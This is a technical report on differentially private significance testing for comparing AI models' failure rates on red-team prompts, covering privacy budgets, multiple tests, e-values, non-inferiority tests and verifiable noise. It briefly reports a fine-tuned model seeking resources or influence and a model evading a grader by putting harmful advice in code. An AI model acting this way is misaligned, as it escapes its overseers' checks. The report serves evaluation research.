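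*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates confidence intervals, paired tests and power from a table of each model's score on each question. Its quick power calculation treats the two models' scores as independent, so for failure rates of 12% and 10% it gives about 3,800 prompts, nearly twice what a paired test needs. The library can also simulate power with an adjustable share of questions whose difficulty affects both models, although Chandrahas considers this setting only indicative. An evaluator planning a private paired test should use the simulation, then separately add the extra prompts needed for privacy.

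The quick calculation does suit an A/B test, where each user sees one version. If each user contributes one pass-or-fail result, the evaluator needs about 3,850 users per version at ε = 1 and 5,300 at ε = 0.1.

Even large benchmarks can be too small to detect the differences that developers report. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024 and earlier, correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. These three gaps were all between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only total scores were public, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.

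### Private audits of real data

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested whether privacy noise would mislead an auditor checking a model for racial bias. They used two public datasets. One covers about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend. The other covers about 221,700 low-income people in New York, and the model predicts who has public health insurance.

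Zaccour and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data and audited it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. For each racial group, the auditor received a confusion matrix, which counts the model's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The researchers added Laplace noise to these counts, with ε between 0.01 and 10, and calculated the gap between the groups. For parole, the gap was the difference in how often the model predicted reoffending. For insurance, it was the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. They compared the results with a 95% confidence interval from the full audit data without noise.

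With 1,000 records, the noisy matrices gave reliable results at an ε of about 0.5 or more. With more than 5,000 records, an ε of 0.05 was enough. Zaccour and colleagues set the sensitivity to 1, which fits the add-or-remove convention, so these ε values double to 1 and 0.1 under the definition used here.

"Reliable" has a fairly loose meaning in these results. It means that the auditor is unlikely to see bias where there is none, to miss real bias, or to blame it on the wrong group. The estimates themselves could be well off. With 1,000 records and an ε of 0.5, between 8% and 63% of them fell inside the baseline interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. (For small gaps, the paper gives identical percentages for 1,000 and 5,000 records, which is probably a copying error.)

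Much of that inaccuracy came from the small samples. When Zaccour and colleagues drew about 1,550 parole records and added no noise, only 50% to 59% of the estimates fell inside the interval. With 1,000 records and their ε of 1, the figures were 52% and 65%. Even without noise, in one case where the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction.

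The simulations support using noisy counts in audits, but they are an imperfect guide to small differences between models. Zaccour and colleagues created the large gaps artificially, by moving 95% of the people with positive predictions into the disadvantaged group. Noise too small to hide gaps that large could still hide a 2-point improvement.

A fairness metric also compares different people under one model, so it can't benefit from pairing. By the formula above, a paired comparison of two models could detect an improvement of 2.9 points with 1,000 prompts at ε = 1, or 2.0 points with 5,000 prompts at ε = 0.1. But an auditor who received only a confusion matrix for each model couldn't run a paired test.

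## What happens when many versions are compared on the same data?

The sample sizes given so far are for a single comparison. A developer preparing a release may produce twenty candidate versions in a few months, and an evaluator with one private set of prompts will want to test them all. Each published result uses some of the privacy budget, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. The developer may also start tuning the model to the test set.

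### One budget for twenty versions

Under basic composition, the ε values of separate releases add up. If a total of 1 is split evenly, each of 20 comparisons gets 0.05. The difference b − c then needs noise with a scale of 2/0.05 = 40, a standard deviation of about 57 failures. For a version that does as well as the new model in the running example, z falls from 2.77 to 0.69. The evaluator would need 8,960 prompts for 80% power instead of 2,040. If each record is a red-teamer who wrote 20 prompts, the noise scale rises to 800, which makes the results useless.

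The evaluator can't avoid this by publishing every result at ε = 1. An adversary who starts with even odds about one prompt can become up to 73% sure after one such result and up to 88% sure after two. Twenty results have a total ε of 20, which gives practically no protection.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that basic composition is the best possible rule under the strict definition if one record can shift every result by its full sensitivity. That can happen here, because replacing one prompt can lower all 20 differences by 2.

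But the adversary learns the maximum amount only if all 20 noise values fall on the same side. Steinke points out that this is very unlikely, and here the probability is about one in a million. An evaluator who accepts a small δ can ignore such rare cases and add less noise.

### Slower growth with Gaussian noise

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced an accounting method that suits Gaussian noise. A release with sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ has a cost of ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). The costs of successive releases add up, and the total converts back to the usual terms by

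ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, ρ can be at most 0.0208. Each of 20 comparisons gets 0.00104, so σ is about 44. This conversion slightly overestimates the noise needed, and Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian noise lowers σ to about 33. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) develops a closely related method that tracks the privacy loss in more detail and works for many other kinds of noise.

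With Gaussian noise the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, while with Laplace noise and basic composition it grows in proportion to the number. The table shows both for a total ε of 1, using the exact formula for Gaussian noise and assuming a known discordance rate:

| Comparisons | Laplace noise (standard deviation) | z | Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | z |
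|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 7.5 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.00 | 17 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 57 | 0.69 | 33 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 283 | 0.14 | 75 | 0.53 |

Gaussian noise is better than Laplace noise from about seven comparisons on. With 20 comparisons and Gaussian noise, the evaluator needs about 5,750 prompts for 80% power. Most of the gain over Laplace noise comes from changing the noise itself. If the evaluator keeps Laplace noise and only switches to concentrated accounting, each comparison's share of the privacy budget rises from 0.05 to about 0.055.

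The size of Gaussian noise's advantage depends on how one equates the two guarantees. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, compare them by the success of an adversary who knows every other record. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, or μ = ε/3 where low-probability events don't matter. Gaussian noise does better under both. For a total ε of 1 split over 20 comparisons, the first gives each comparison a σ of about 45 and a z of 0.85, and the second gives a σ of about 27 and a z of 1.32.

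However, *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) shows that reported privacy parameters can be misleading. It compares a Laplace and a Gaussian mechanism at five false-positive rates for the adversary. Laplace noise was safer at the three lowest rates and Gaussian noise at the two highest. But reporting ε and δ made Laplace noise look safer at all five, and reporting μ made Gaussian noise look safer at all five.

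The evaluator can reduce the noise further by releasing one noisy failure count for each of the 21 versions, including the old one, and letting readers subtract. Replacing a prompt changes each count by at most 1, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 17 per count is enough. The difference between any two counts then has noise with a standard deviation of about 24 instead of 33, and readers can make all 210 possible comparisons. In the running example, z rises to 1.43. Readers can't calculate the discordance rate from the counts, but they can bound it, because two versions with 240 and 200 failures can't disagree on more than 440 prompts. If they assume 440 disagreements, z is still 1.25. This method is a new derivation, and it also helps with Laplace noise if there are at least three new versions.

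### What fresh prompts save

If each comparison uses new prompts from new people, the privacy budgets don't accumulate. Every comparison can then use ε = 1, and with 2,000 new prompts z is again 2.77. If each person counts as one record, the people must be new too, because a red-teamer who writes prompts for all 20 sets has a total ε of 20.

Twenty fresh sets of 2,040 prompts require 40,800 prompts in total, while one reused set requires 8,960 with Laplace noise and fewer with Gaussian noise. But fresh sets require fewer answers from the models (about 82,000 instead of 188,000), because only two versions answer each prompt. Because they require more prompts, fresh sets suit a company with a steady supply of user conversations better than a red team. Dividing the existing 2,000 prompts into 20 sets of 100 would not work, since z would be only 0.47.

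### What the budget has to cover

Evaluators often break a comparison down by type of harm. If each prompt belongs to exactly one category, replacing a prompt changes the category differences by at most 2 in total, so the evaluator can publish every category difference with the same noise scale as a single overall difference. But the individual results are weak. With ten equal categories and the same rate of improvement in each, z at ε = 1 is about 0.8 per category. Adding the ten noisy differences gives an overall z of 2.4 instead of 2.8.

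A second breakdown, such as by user language, reuses the same prompts and needs its own share of the privacy budget. Two breakdowns for each of 20 versions make 40 releases, each with an ε of 0.025. If a prompt can have three harm labels, the sensitivity of the category results triples.

Unpublished results can also use the privacy budget. Suppose the evaluator calculates exact results for all 20 versions and publishes noisy ones only for those that did significantly better. The list of published versions then depends on the exact data, and a single prompt could change whether a version appears on it. A single prompt could likewise change which version the company launches if it chooses based on exact internal results. An internal result uses none of the budget only if it stays with people who are allowed to see the data and influences nothing that others can observe.

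The evaluator can solve this by adding noise to every result before anyone uses it to make a choice. Choosing among noisy results is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. Steinke proves that, under concentrated accounting, the total privacy loss can still be calculated by adding the losses from each analysis, even when later analyses depend on earlier noisy results.

### False positives are a separate problem

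Suppose none of the 20 versions is better or worse than the old one. At a cut-off of 0.05, the evaluator should expect one false positive among the 20 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the announced results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/20 and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. The running example's p-value without privacy noise, 0.0047, would fail Holm's test but would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least one other version had a p-value as small. Holm's guarantee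 holds however the tests are related, while Benjamini–Hochberg's requires them to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

The corrections must include every comparison the evaluator made, reported or not. Chandrahas built this into evalci, which corrects for all pairs of models by default.

These corrections have no effect on privacy. They are post-processing when applied to private p-values, so they use no budget, but they don't restore any either. Likewise, a generous privacy budget doesn't reduce false positives. An evaluator with 20 versions has to pay for both. The table gives the prompts needed for 80% power to detect the running example's improvement:

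| | Cut-off of 0.05 | Holm's strictest cut-off, 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,960 | 3,730 |
| Gaussian noise, total ε = 1 | 5,750 | 8,580 |

### Overfitting to a reused test set

Corrections for multiple tests assume that the versions don't depend on the test set. In practice, developers look at each result before building the next version. After enough rounds, they may have selected changes that happen to work on these 2,000 prompts but not on others.

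Differential privacy also limits overfitting to the evaluation prompts. If the results barely depend on any one prompt, a version built in response to them can't be closely fitted to individual prompts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turned this idea into a practical method, the reusable holdout. An analyst develops hypotheses on a training set and checks them against a holdout set. If the two results agree within a noisy tolerance, the method returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with noise added. The analyst can check a very large number of hypotheses because only the disagreements reveal much about the holdout. An evaluator could do the same with public prompts as the training set and private ones as the holdout.

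*The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, appeared in the same year and describes a competition leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Competitors therefore can't build on tiny random gains. This prevents overfitting but doesn't guarantee privacy, because the cut-off is sharp and one record can decide whether the published score changes.

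According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the reusable holdout reveals a noisy p-value whenever an analyst proposes a hypothesis that overfits the training data, so it can handle only a number of such hypotheses proportional to the square of the holdout's size. For a set of 2,000 prompts, that is still far more than 20, although the exact limit depends on constant factors.

A privacy budget that protects individuals reasonably well may be too large to rule out overfitting. The definition of differential privacy implies that the average failure rate on the reused set is at least e^(−ε) times the true rate, where ε is the total privacy budget used for everything the developer has learned from the set. With a total of 1, a version that fails on 10% of prompts could in the worst case appear to fail on only 3.7% on average. With a total of 0.1, the lowest average is 9.0%.

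Typical overfitting is much milder. Suppose a developer submits 20 variants that are all exactly as good as the old model, and their results vary independently. With exact results, the luckiest variant would have about 26 fewer failures than the old model, a lead of 1.3 percentage points. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 33, the developer selects mostly for lucky noise, so the winner's real lead on the test set would be only about 10 failures, but its published lead would be about 68. The noise reduces overfitting to the test set but makes the best published result even less trustworthy, so the evaluator still needs the corrections for multiple tests.

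### Private e-values

An evaluator may not know in advance how many prompts a comparison will need. Checking an ordinary p-value after every batch and stopping once it falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. An e-value of 20 or more is significant at the 5% level, because a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of multiplying the stake by 20.

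A paired version for two models is easy to derive. For each prompt, let D be +1 if only the old model fails, −1 if only the new model fails, and 0 otherwise. The e-value is

E = product over all prompts of (1 + 0.2 × D).

If the models are equally good, D averages 0, so each factor averages 1. The product also averages 1 if the prompts are independent. In the running example, E = 1.2^120 × 0.8^80, or about 56. Ties contribute a factor of 1, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the discordance rate, which caused problems for the private versions of McNemar's test. The formula also works for graded differences between −1 and 1.

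The evaluator must choose the bet of 0.2 beforehand. It is the best choice if the old model fails on 60% of the discordant prompts, as planned here. With a bet of 0.1 or 0.3, E would be only about 20. Even with the best bet, an e-value is less powerful than an ordinary test. With 2,000 prompts, the e-value would exceed 20 about 64% of the time, while a one-sided McNemar's test would detect the improvement about 88% of the time.

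Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, show how to make any e-value private if it has a finite log-sensitivity, meaning the most its logarithm can change when one record changes. They multiply it by random noise:

private E = E × e^(−ξ).

Ordinary noise centred on zero would make the e-value invalid, because the exponential function magnifies upward errors more than downward ones and the average would rise above 1. Csillag and Mesquita therefore shift ξ upwards just enough to keep the average of e^(−ξ) at 1. With Laplace noise, the scale s is the log-sensitivity divided by ε, and the shift is −ln(1 − s²).

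They define neighbours by adding or removing a record. If neighbours differ by replacing a record instead, the log-sensitivity of the paired e-value is ln(1.2/0.8), or about 0.41. At ε = 1 the shift is 0.18, which reduces the typical published value from 56 to 47. The noise can still change the published value a lot, but the value stays above 20 about 94% of the time. Over fresh samples of prompts, privacy lowers power only from 64% to 62%.

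The penalty per prompt is the shift divided by n, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. It reduces the expected growth in the logarithm by about 4% with 2,000 prompts and 45% with 200.

Laplace noise works only if ε is larger than the log-sensitivity, so at ε = 0.1 the method fails with a bet of 0.2. Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* by mixing each factor with 1, which for the paired e-value means betting less. They also prove a limit on how fast any private e-value can grow. In the running example at ε = 0.1, this limit corresponds to a bet of 0.05 and a typical e-value of at most 5.8 with 2,000 prompts. Reaching a typical e-value of 20 would take at least 3,400 prompts.

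Csillag and Mesquita compared their method with the test of tests on simulated yes-or-no data. Their method usually gave much stronger evidence when the null hypothesis was far from the truth, but the results were mixed when it was close. A small difference between two models is more like the close case.

### When to multiply and when to average

If the private e-value after 2,000 prompts is 12, the evaluator can collect more prompts from new people, calculate a second private e-value on them, and multiply the two. The product is still a valid e-value, even if the evaluator decided to continue only after seeing the first result. The privacy budget doesn't grow, because the added prompts come from different people.

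Multiplying e-values from the same prompts is wrong because multiplying the value of 56 by itself, for example, would give more than 3,000 without any new evidence. The evaluator may average e-values from the same data, such as those from two different judges, but two private e-values with ε = 1 each use a total privacy budget of 2. Averaging the e-values of 20 versions tests only whether at least one of them is better. To claim that a particular version is better, the evaluator can apply a simple correction that raises the cut-off from 20 to 400.

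Multiplication makes it possible to monitor a model continuously. In one experiment, Csillag and Mesquita tracked a classifier's error rate in batches of 128 records and simulated a deterioration partway through. With Gaussian noise, the private version often raised the alarm almost as soon as the non-private one. Detecting small improvements requires larger batches because the penalty applies to every batch. In the running example at ε = 1, the penalty exceeds the expected gain for batches of fewer than about 90 prompts.

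Jacobsen and colleagues designed a schedule of batch sizes that works well whenever the evaluator stops, after some minimum. They compared it with DP-SPRT, a recent private version of the sequential probability ratio test. On simulated yes-or-no data, their method consistently needed fewer records than DP-SPRT, even though DP-SPRT was designed for this kind of data. The simulation covered only one family of problems, with 100 trials per setting and a known success rate under each hypothesis.

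### A model trained on the prompts

The privacy budget for the published comparison does not cover the models themselves. If a developer trains a new version on the evaluation prompts, that version may repeat some of them when prompted in the right way. Releasing the model is then another release of the data, usually without any added noise.

Training on the prompts also breaks the privacy guarantee for the comparison. The sensitivity of 2 assumes that replacing one prompt leaves the models unchanged. If the new version was trained on the prompts, replacing one could change its answers to all the others, and b − c could in principle change by about 2,000. The result would also be misleading, as on any test a model has already seen.

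Developers can use the published noisy results to guide their work without further privacy loss, because this is post-processing. They can't use the prompts, the exact scores or a list of failed examples. To train on user conversations that are also in the test set, they would have to use differentially private training, which adds noise to each model update, and count its privacy loss toward the total. It is simpler to train and test on conversations from different people.

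## What may a reader conclude from a private significance claim?

Suppose the evaluator announces that the new model fails significantly less often than the old one, with p = 0.006 and ε = 1. Readers can't see the prompts, the answers or the exact counts. The p-value accounts for both the random choice of prompts and the privacy noise. It therefore supports only the claim that this grader would fail the new model less often over the population of prompts that these 2,000 represent.

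### What a significant result supports

The claim doesn't extend to ordinary use, because red-teamers write prompts to break a model. It also doesn't mean that the new model is safe. The new model still fails on about 10% of the prompts, and it could be worse than the old one on one type of harm.

Pairing cancels the effect of a grader's strictness, but Kaplan notes that the comparison still misses a change in behaviour that occurs entirely in content the grader fails to assess. For example, if the grader ignores code and the new model puts its harmful advice in code, the new model will look safer.

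The result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take opportunities to expand its own resources or influence. When the model reasoned before answering, as it does by default, its share of acceptable answers was about 1 percentage point below that of a model trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, its share was 30 points below the other model's.

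Readers also need to know that the tested model is the one the company released. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and release another, because the most marketable version may not perform best in tests. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design.

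Heavy privacy noise can also make significant results overstate an improvement. At ε = 0.1, the noisy difference has to reach 65 failures, or 3.25 percentage points, to be significant. If the true improvement is 2 points, every significant result in the better model's favour will overstate it by more than half. Readers should look at the confidence interval before they quote the estimate.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

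The exact counts in the running example, 120 and 80, are strong evidence of an improvement (p = 0.005 without privacy). At ε = 0.1, the evaluator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to the difference of 40. The noisy difference reaches the significance threshold of 65 only if the noise is at least +25, which happens about 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the evaluator would report no significant difference. The published difference would be negative about 7% of the time.

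Over fresh samples of prompts, the test would detect a true 2-point improvement only 18% of the time, compared with 81% without privacy. Readers can work out this power from ε and the number of prompts before they see any result. If the power was that low, a null result is almost no evidence about whether the models differ.

The interval shows which differences remain possible. If the evaluator publishes a difference of 40 at ε = 0.1, the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, where positive numbers mean that the new model is better. This interval includes zero, but as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states, "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." Kaplan summarises null results with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which here is 4.6 points either way.

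### Testing "no worse than before"

Developers often want to claim only that a new version is no less safe than the old one, and a non-inferiority test can support this claim. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least a margin set in advance, so the developer has to produce evidence against a regression that large, and failing to find one is not enough.

With a margin of 1 percentage point on 2,000 prompts, the new model would be unacceptably worse if it failed on 20 more prompts than the old one. The test statistic is

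z = (D̃ + 20)/√(2,000r + 8/ε²),

where D̃ is the noisy value of b − c and r is the discordance rate. At ε = 1, with D̃ = 40 and r = 10%, z is 60/√208, or about 4.2. The cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.645, so the new model passes easily. Equivalently, the evaluator can calculate a lower 95% confidence bound on the improvement and check that it is above −1 point. The bound is (40 − 1.645 × 14.4)/2,000, or 0.8 points.

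The table first gives the results for a published difference of 40, then what to expect when two models are equally good. At ε = 0.1, the first three values account for the shape of the Laplace noise.

| | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 95% bound on the improvement | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Conclusion | Better | Better | No worse by 1 point |
| Chance that an equally good model passes | 41% | 40% | 14% |
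| Prompts needed to raise that chance to 80% | 6,200 | 6,300 | 10,800 |

At ε = 0.1 the evaluator can't say that the new model is better, but can say that it isn't worse by a full point. If the evaluator replaces the assumed discordance rate with a cautious upper limit from the noisy total, the bound falls to 0.6 points at ε = 1 and to −0.9 at ε = 0.1, just above the −1 threshold. In the last two rows, where the models are equally good, 2,000 prompts are usually too few to demonstrate this to within 1 point, even without noise.

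This paired test is a new derivation. The nearest published method, from *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (Pareek, Molinari and colleagues, 2026), is a private test of whether the rates in two separate groups differ by less than a margin in either direction. Pareek and colleagues knew of no earlier private equivalence test for a specific quantity such as a difference in rates. They simulate the sampling error and the privacy noise, work out which true rate would have produced each group's published value, and repeat this 1,000 times. The test supports equivalence if the middle 90% of the resulting differences lies entirely inside the margins.

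In simulations with a margin of 10 points, the test's false-positive rate stayed at or below about 5% at every ε. With ε of 0.5 or more, the test had nearly the same power as the ordinary one. With smaller ε and 400 people or fewer per group, power dropped quickly. A company could use the method for an A/B test, although a margin of 1 point would require far more users.

A 1-point margin is strict by the standards of other fields. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a drug trial, CAP-IT, that accepted a lower dose with a margin of 8 points. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed models still write code as well, using a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks. Even with that wider margin, two of the model sizes narrowly missed significance, with adjusted p-values of 0.051.

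But even a 1-point margin is too large when safety failures are rare. If the old model fails on 0.5% of prompts, a 1-point margin would allow the new one to fail on almost 1.5%. Small losses can also accumulate over successive releases, because each version can be half a point worse than the last and still pass if the test set is large. The evaluator can prevent this by comparing every version with the same early reference model.

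### How the choice of settings can hide a regression

Suppose the new model is really 2 points worse, and the developer wants to report that tests "found no significant regression". The easiest way is to choose a very small ε and describe it as strong privacy. Defining the record as everything a red-teamer wrote has a similar effect, and so does choosing a weak test. A non-inferiority test removes this advantage:

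| Settings, with 2,000 prompts | Chance that an ordinary test finds a difference | Chance that the worse model passes as non-inferior |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, prompt as record | 79% | 0.1% |
| ε = 0.1, prompt as record | 18% | 2% |
| ε = 0.01, prompt as record | 5% | 5% |
| ε = 1, red-teamer as record (20 prompts each) | 8% | 3% |
| ε = 1, coin toss for each tie | 15% | 2% |

A model that is 2 points worse passes the non-inferiority test at most one time in twenty, however much noise the developer chooses. The developer then has the opposite incentive, to choose a large ε and a small record so that a good model passes, which puts the people in the data at risk instead.

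A dishonest publisher could also redraw the noise until the result looks good. At ε = 0.1, the running example comes out significant 14% of the time with one draw, but 79% of the time with the best of ten. If the models had tied, with 100 discordant prompts each way, the best of ten would still show a significant advantage for the new model 18% of the time. Redrawing also weakens privacy, because choosing among ten noisy values can use ten times the stated privacy budget.

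A publisher who watches the results arrive can also choose to release them when they look favourable. Private e-values keep a significance claim valid even then, as do the confidence sequences that Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2023) propose in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value, so looking early does not weaken the guarantee.

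### Who should set the rules?

There is a good case for letting data owners choose ε. They know what the data contain, they answer for any leak, and they may refuse to share the data if an outsider imposes a large ε. Where users add noise to their own data, Waudby-Smith and colleagues let each person set their own ε, and let the data collector adjust it over time, as long as each choice depends only on noisy data already collected.

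The table above shows that a developer who picks the settings can determine the result, which is the case for outside rules. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires the margin to be fixed before anyone sees the data, as drug trial regulators do. The same reasoning applies to ε, the record, the test and the release date.

The data owner can define what counts as one record and set the largest acceptable ε. An outside party can then set the test, the margin, the number of prompts and the release date, and reject any plan with less than 80% power. If the owner's limit on ε makes that power unattainable, the published finding should be that nobody could test the claim. If the developer holds its users' conversations, someone other than the developer should set the limit on ε, because the users bear the risk.

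Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators may need to keep their methods and metrics secret, because announcing every detail in advance could help the developer prepare for the test. The evaluator can instead deposit the plan with a third party and publish it with the result.

### Noise from users' own devices

So far a trusted evaluator has held the exact data and added the noise. Under local privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so no one has to trust the collector. The result is noisier because every user's answer contributes noise. At ε = 1, a trusted evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to a count. If 2,000 users each randomise a yes-or-no answer instead, the noise in the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 43.

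Ding, Nori and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Population Means under Local Differential Privacy*, designed a local method for A/B tests in which each user sends one random bit. A higher private score makes a 1 more likely, but either bit is always possible. In a two-sided version of their formula, the number of users needed for each model is

n = 2.80²/(2p²), where p = d × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

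For failure rates of 12% and 10%, d is 0.02, so each version needs about 46,000 users at ε = 1 and 3.9 million at ε = 0.1. A trusted evaluator would need 3,850 at ε = 1 and 5,300 at ε = 0.1. Ding and colleagues also tested the method on data from 20 million users. At ε = 5, a much weaker privacy guarantee, the method needed about three times as many users as an ordinary test.

Pairing doesn't help this method if each device sends only one bit. If a device could score both models on the user's conversation and send one bit about the difference, with ties decided by a fair coin toss, the comparison would need about 92,000 users in total, the same as the A/B test. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow reports with more than two values. With three values, for better, worse and tied, the total falls to about 68,000, still 33 times what a trusted evaluator needs.

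Local privacy also gives dishonest users more influence. To correct for the noise, the collector gives each report extra weight, so at ε = 0.1 a user who falsely reports a failure adds 10.5 to the estimated count. Cryptography can force devices to follow the procedure, but users who see their random report may still withhold one they dislike. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) presents a protocol that allows users to withhold reports in exchange for speed. An earlier system that hid the report from the user took more than 20 minutes of computing on each side, while the new protocol takes less than half a second per user. The protocol greatly reduces the damage attackers can do to data with many categories. It helps much less with yes-or-no answers, where a user at ε = 0.1 who sends only favourable reports still adds about 5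 to the count on average.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each device adds a little noise and hides its value with cryptography, so the server learns only the total. The combined noise is roughly what a trusted evaluator would have added. *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* (Chen, Cormode and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this to A/B tests. Each user sends noisy versions of the outcome and its square, so the server can estimate both the average and its variance, and the confidence interval accounts for the privacy noise.

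Their method compares separate groups, but a similar one could sum paired differences if each device held both models' scores. That version would need only slightly more users than a trusted evaluator does. Neither approach suits the red-team example, because the evaluator already holds all the prompts.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A trusted evaluator could still cheat. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe noise as a "smokescreen" for a publisher who alters a result and blames the difference on privacy. The publisher can't prove innocence by revealing the noise, because subtracting it would give the exact count. They solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs:

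1. The publisher secretly chooses a long list of zeros and ones and publishes a commitment to each, which works like a sealed envelope. The publisher can't change the contents, and nobody else can read them.
2. The publisher and a verifier generate the same number of public coin tosses together, so that neither controls the outcome.
3. Wherever the public coin lands heads, the publisher swaps the secret zero for a one or the reverse. The new list is random if either side was honest, but only the publisher knows it.
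4. The publisher adds the list to the true count and publishes the total. The verifier can add up the sealed values without opening them, and so check the total.

Biswas and Cormode's formula gives about 1,220 coins for a count with ε = 1 and a δ of one in 100,000. These coins produce noise with a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise and about 3.7 for normally distributed noise with the same δ, so a sharper analysis should allow less noise.

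The publisher commits before the public coin tosses, so it can't redraw the noise. It can still withhold a disappointing result, so it also needs to promise a release date. The proof doesn't show that the sealed data came from real prompts or that the developer supplied the right model.

For systems that train a model across several servers, *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a check that needs less computation, which is to test statistically whether each server's noise follows the right distribution. This works with thousands of noise values, but a comparison of two models has only one or two, which is too few for a useful test. It is more practical for an outside auditor to supply part of the random seed and rerun the code, or for the evaluator to run the whole calculation in an enclave.

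### Bugs in privacy software

An honest evaluator can also publish a false privacy guarantee by mistake. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets, forces the noisy outputs to be the same both times, and checks whether anything else changed. It also checks whether the values entering the noise step differ by more than the stated sensitivity. They stopped examining each implementation at the first bug, so there may be more.

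Several of the bugs could easily occur in a model comparison:

- One program subtracted two private quantities, each of which could change by 2 in opposite directions, but used a sensitivity lower than the correct value of 4. An evaluator who used a sensitivity of 1 for b − c would make the same mistake and turn a stated ε of 1 into 2.
- Another ran two noisy calculations on the same column and charged the budget for only one.
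- Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact size of the dataset although its definition of privacy made the size secret.
- Many libraries mishandled missing values. If a grader returns no score for one answer, the total may come out as an error, which reveals that such an answer exists.

Cebere and colleagues recommend established tools such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which track sensitivity automatically, and ask developers to state which definition of neighbouring datasets they use. Cryptographic proofs don't catch these bugs because they only show that the program ran as written. Even a correct formula can leak information through the way computers store decimals, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid by using a fixed set of possible outputs. An evaluator can do the same by adding whole-number noise. The evaluator can also replace prompts one at a time in a test dataset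 to confirm that b − c never changes by more than 2.

### A model statement

Suppose the evaluator uses whole-number Laplace noise at ε = 1 and publishes a difference of 37 and a total of 202 discordant prompts. A complete statement could read as follows:

| Item | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new model fails less often than the old one on red-team prompts like these, as our grader scores them (p = 0.028). | The result may not hold for ordinary use, another grader or other settings. |
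| Record | One prompt. | The secret is the wording of each attack. A red-teamer who wrote 20 prompts has a budget of 20, which is practically no protection. |
| Epsilon | 1, for replacing one prompt. | Someone with even odds about one prompt can become at most 73% sure. A budget of 0.1 would leave too little power. |
| Delta | 0. | Laplace noise satisfies the strict definition. |
| Test | Two-sided paired test on the noisy difference, with an upper limit on the discordance rate from the noisy total. | The test includes the privacy noise and needs no public estimate of how often the models disagree. |
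| Sample size | 2,000 prompts, for about 71% power to detect a 2-point improvement. | Readers can judge what a null result would have meant. The plan falls short of 80%, which would take about 2,400 prompts. |
| Comparisons | One, with no earlier release from these prompts. | Further releases would use more budget, and further tests would raise the risk of a false positive. |
| Interval | Improvement of 1.85 points, 95% interval 0.2 to 3.5. | The improvement could be very small. If prompts by the same author had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would be about −0.9 to 4.6. |
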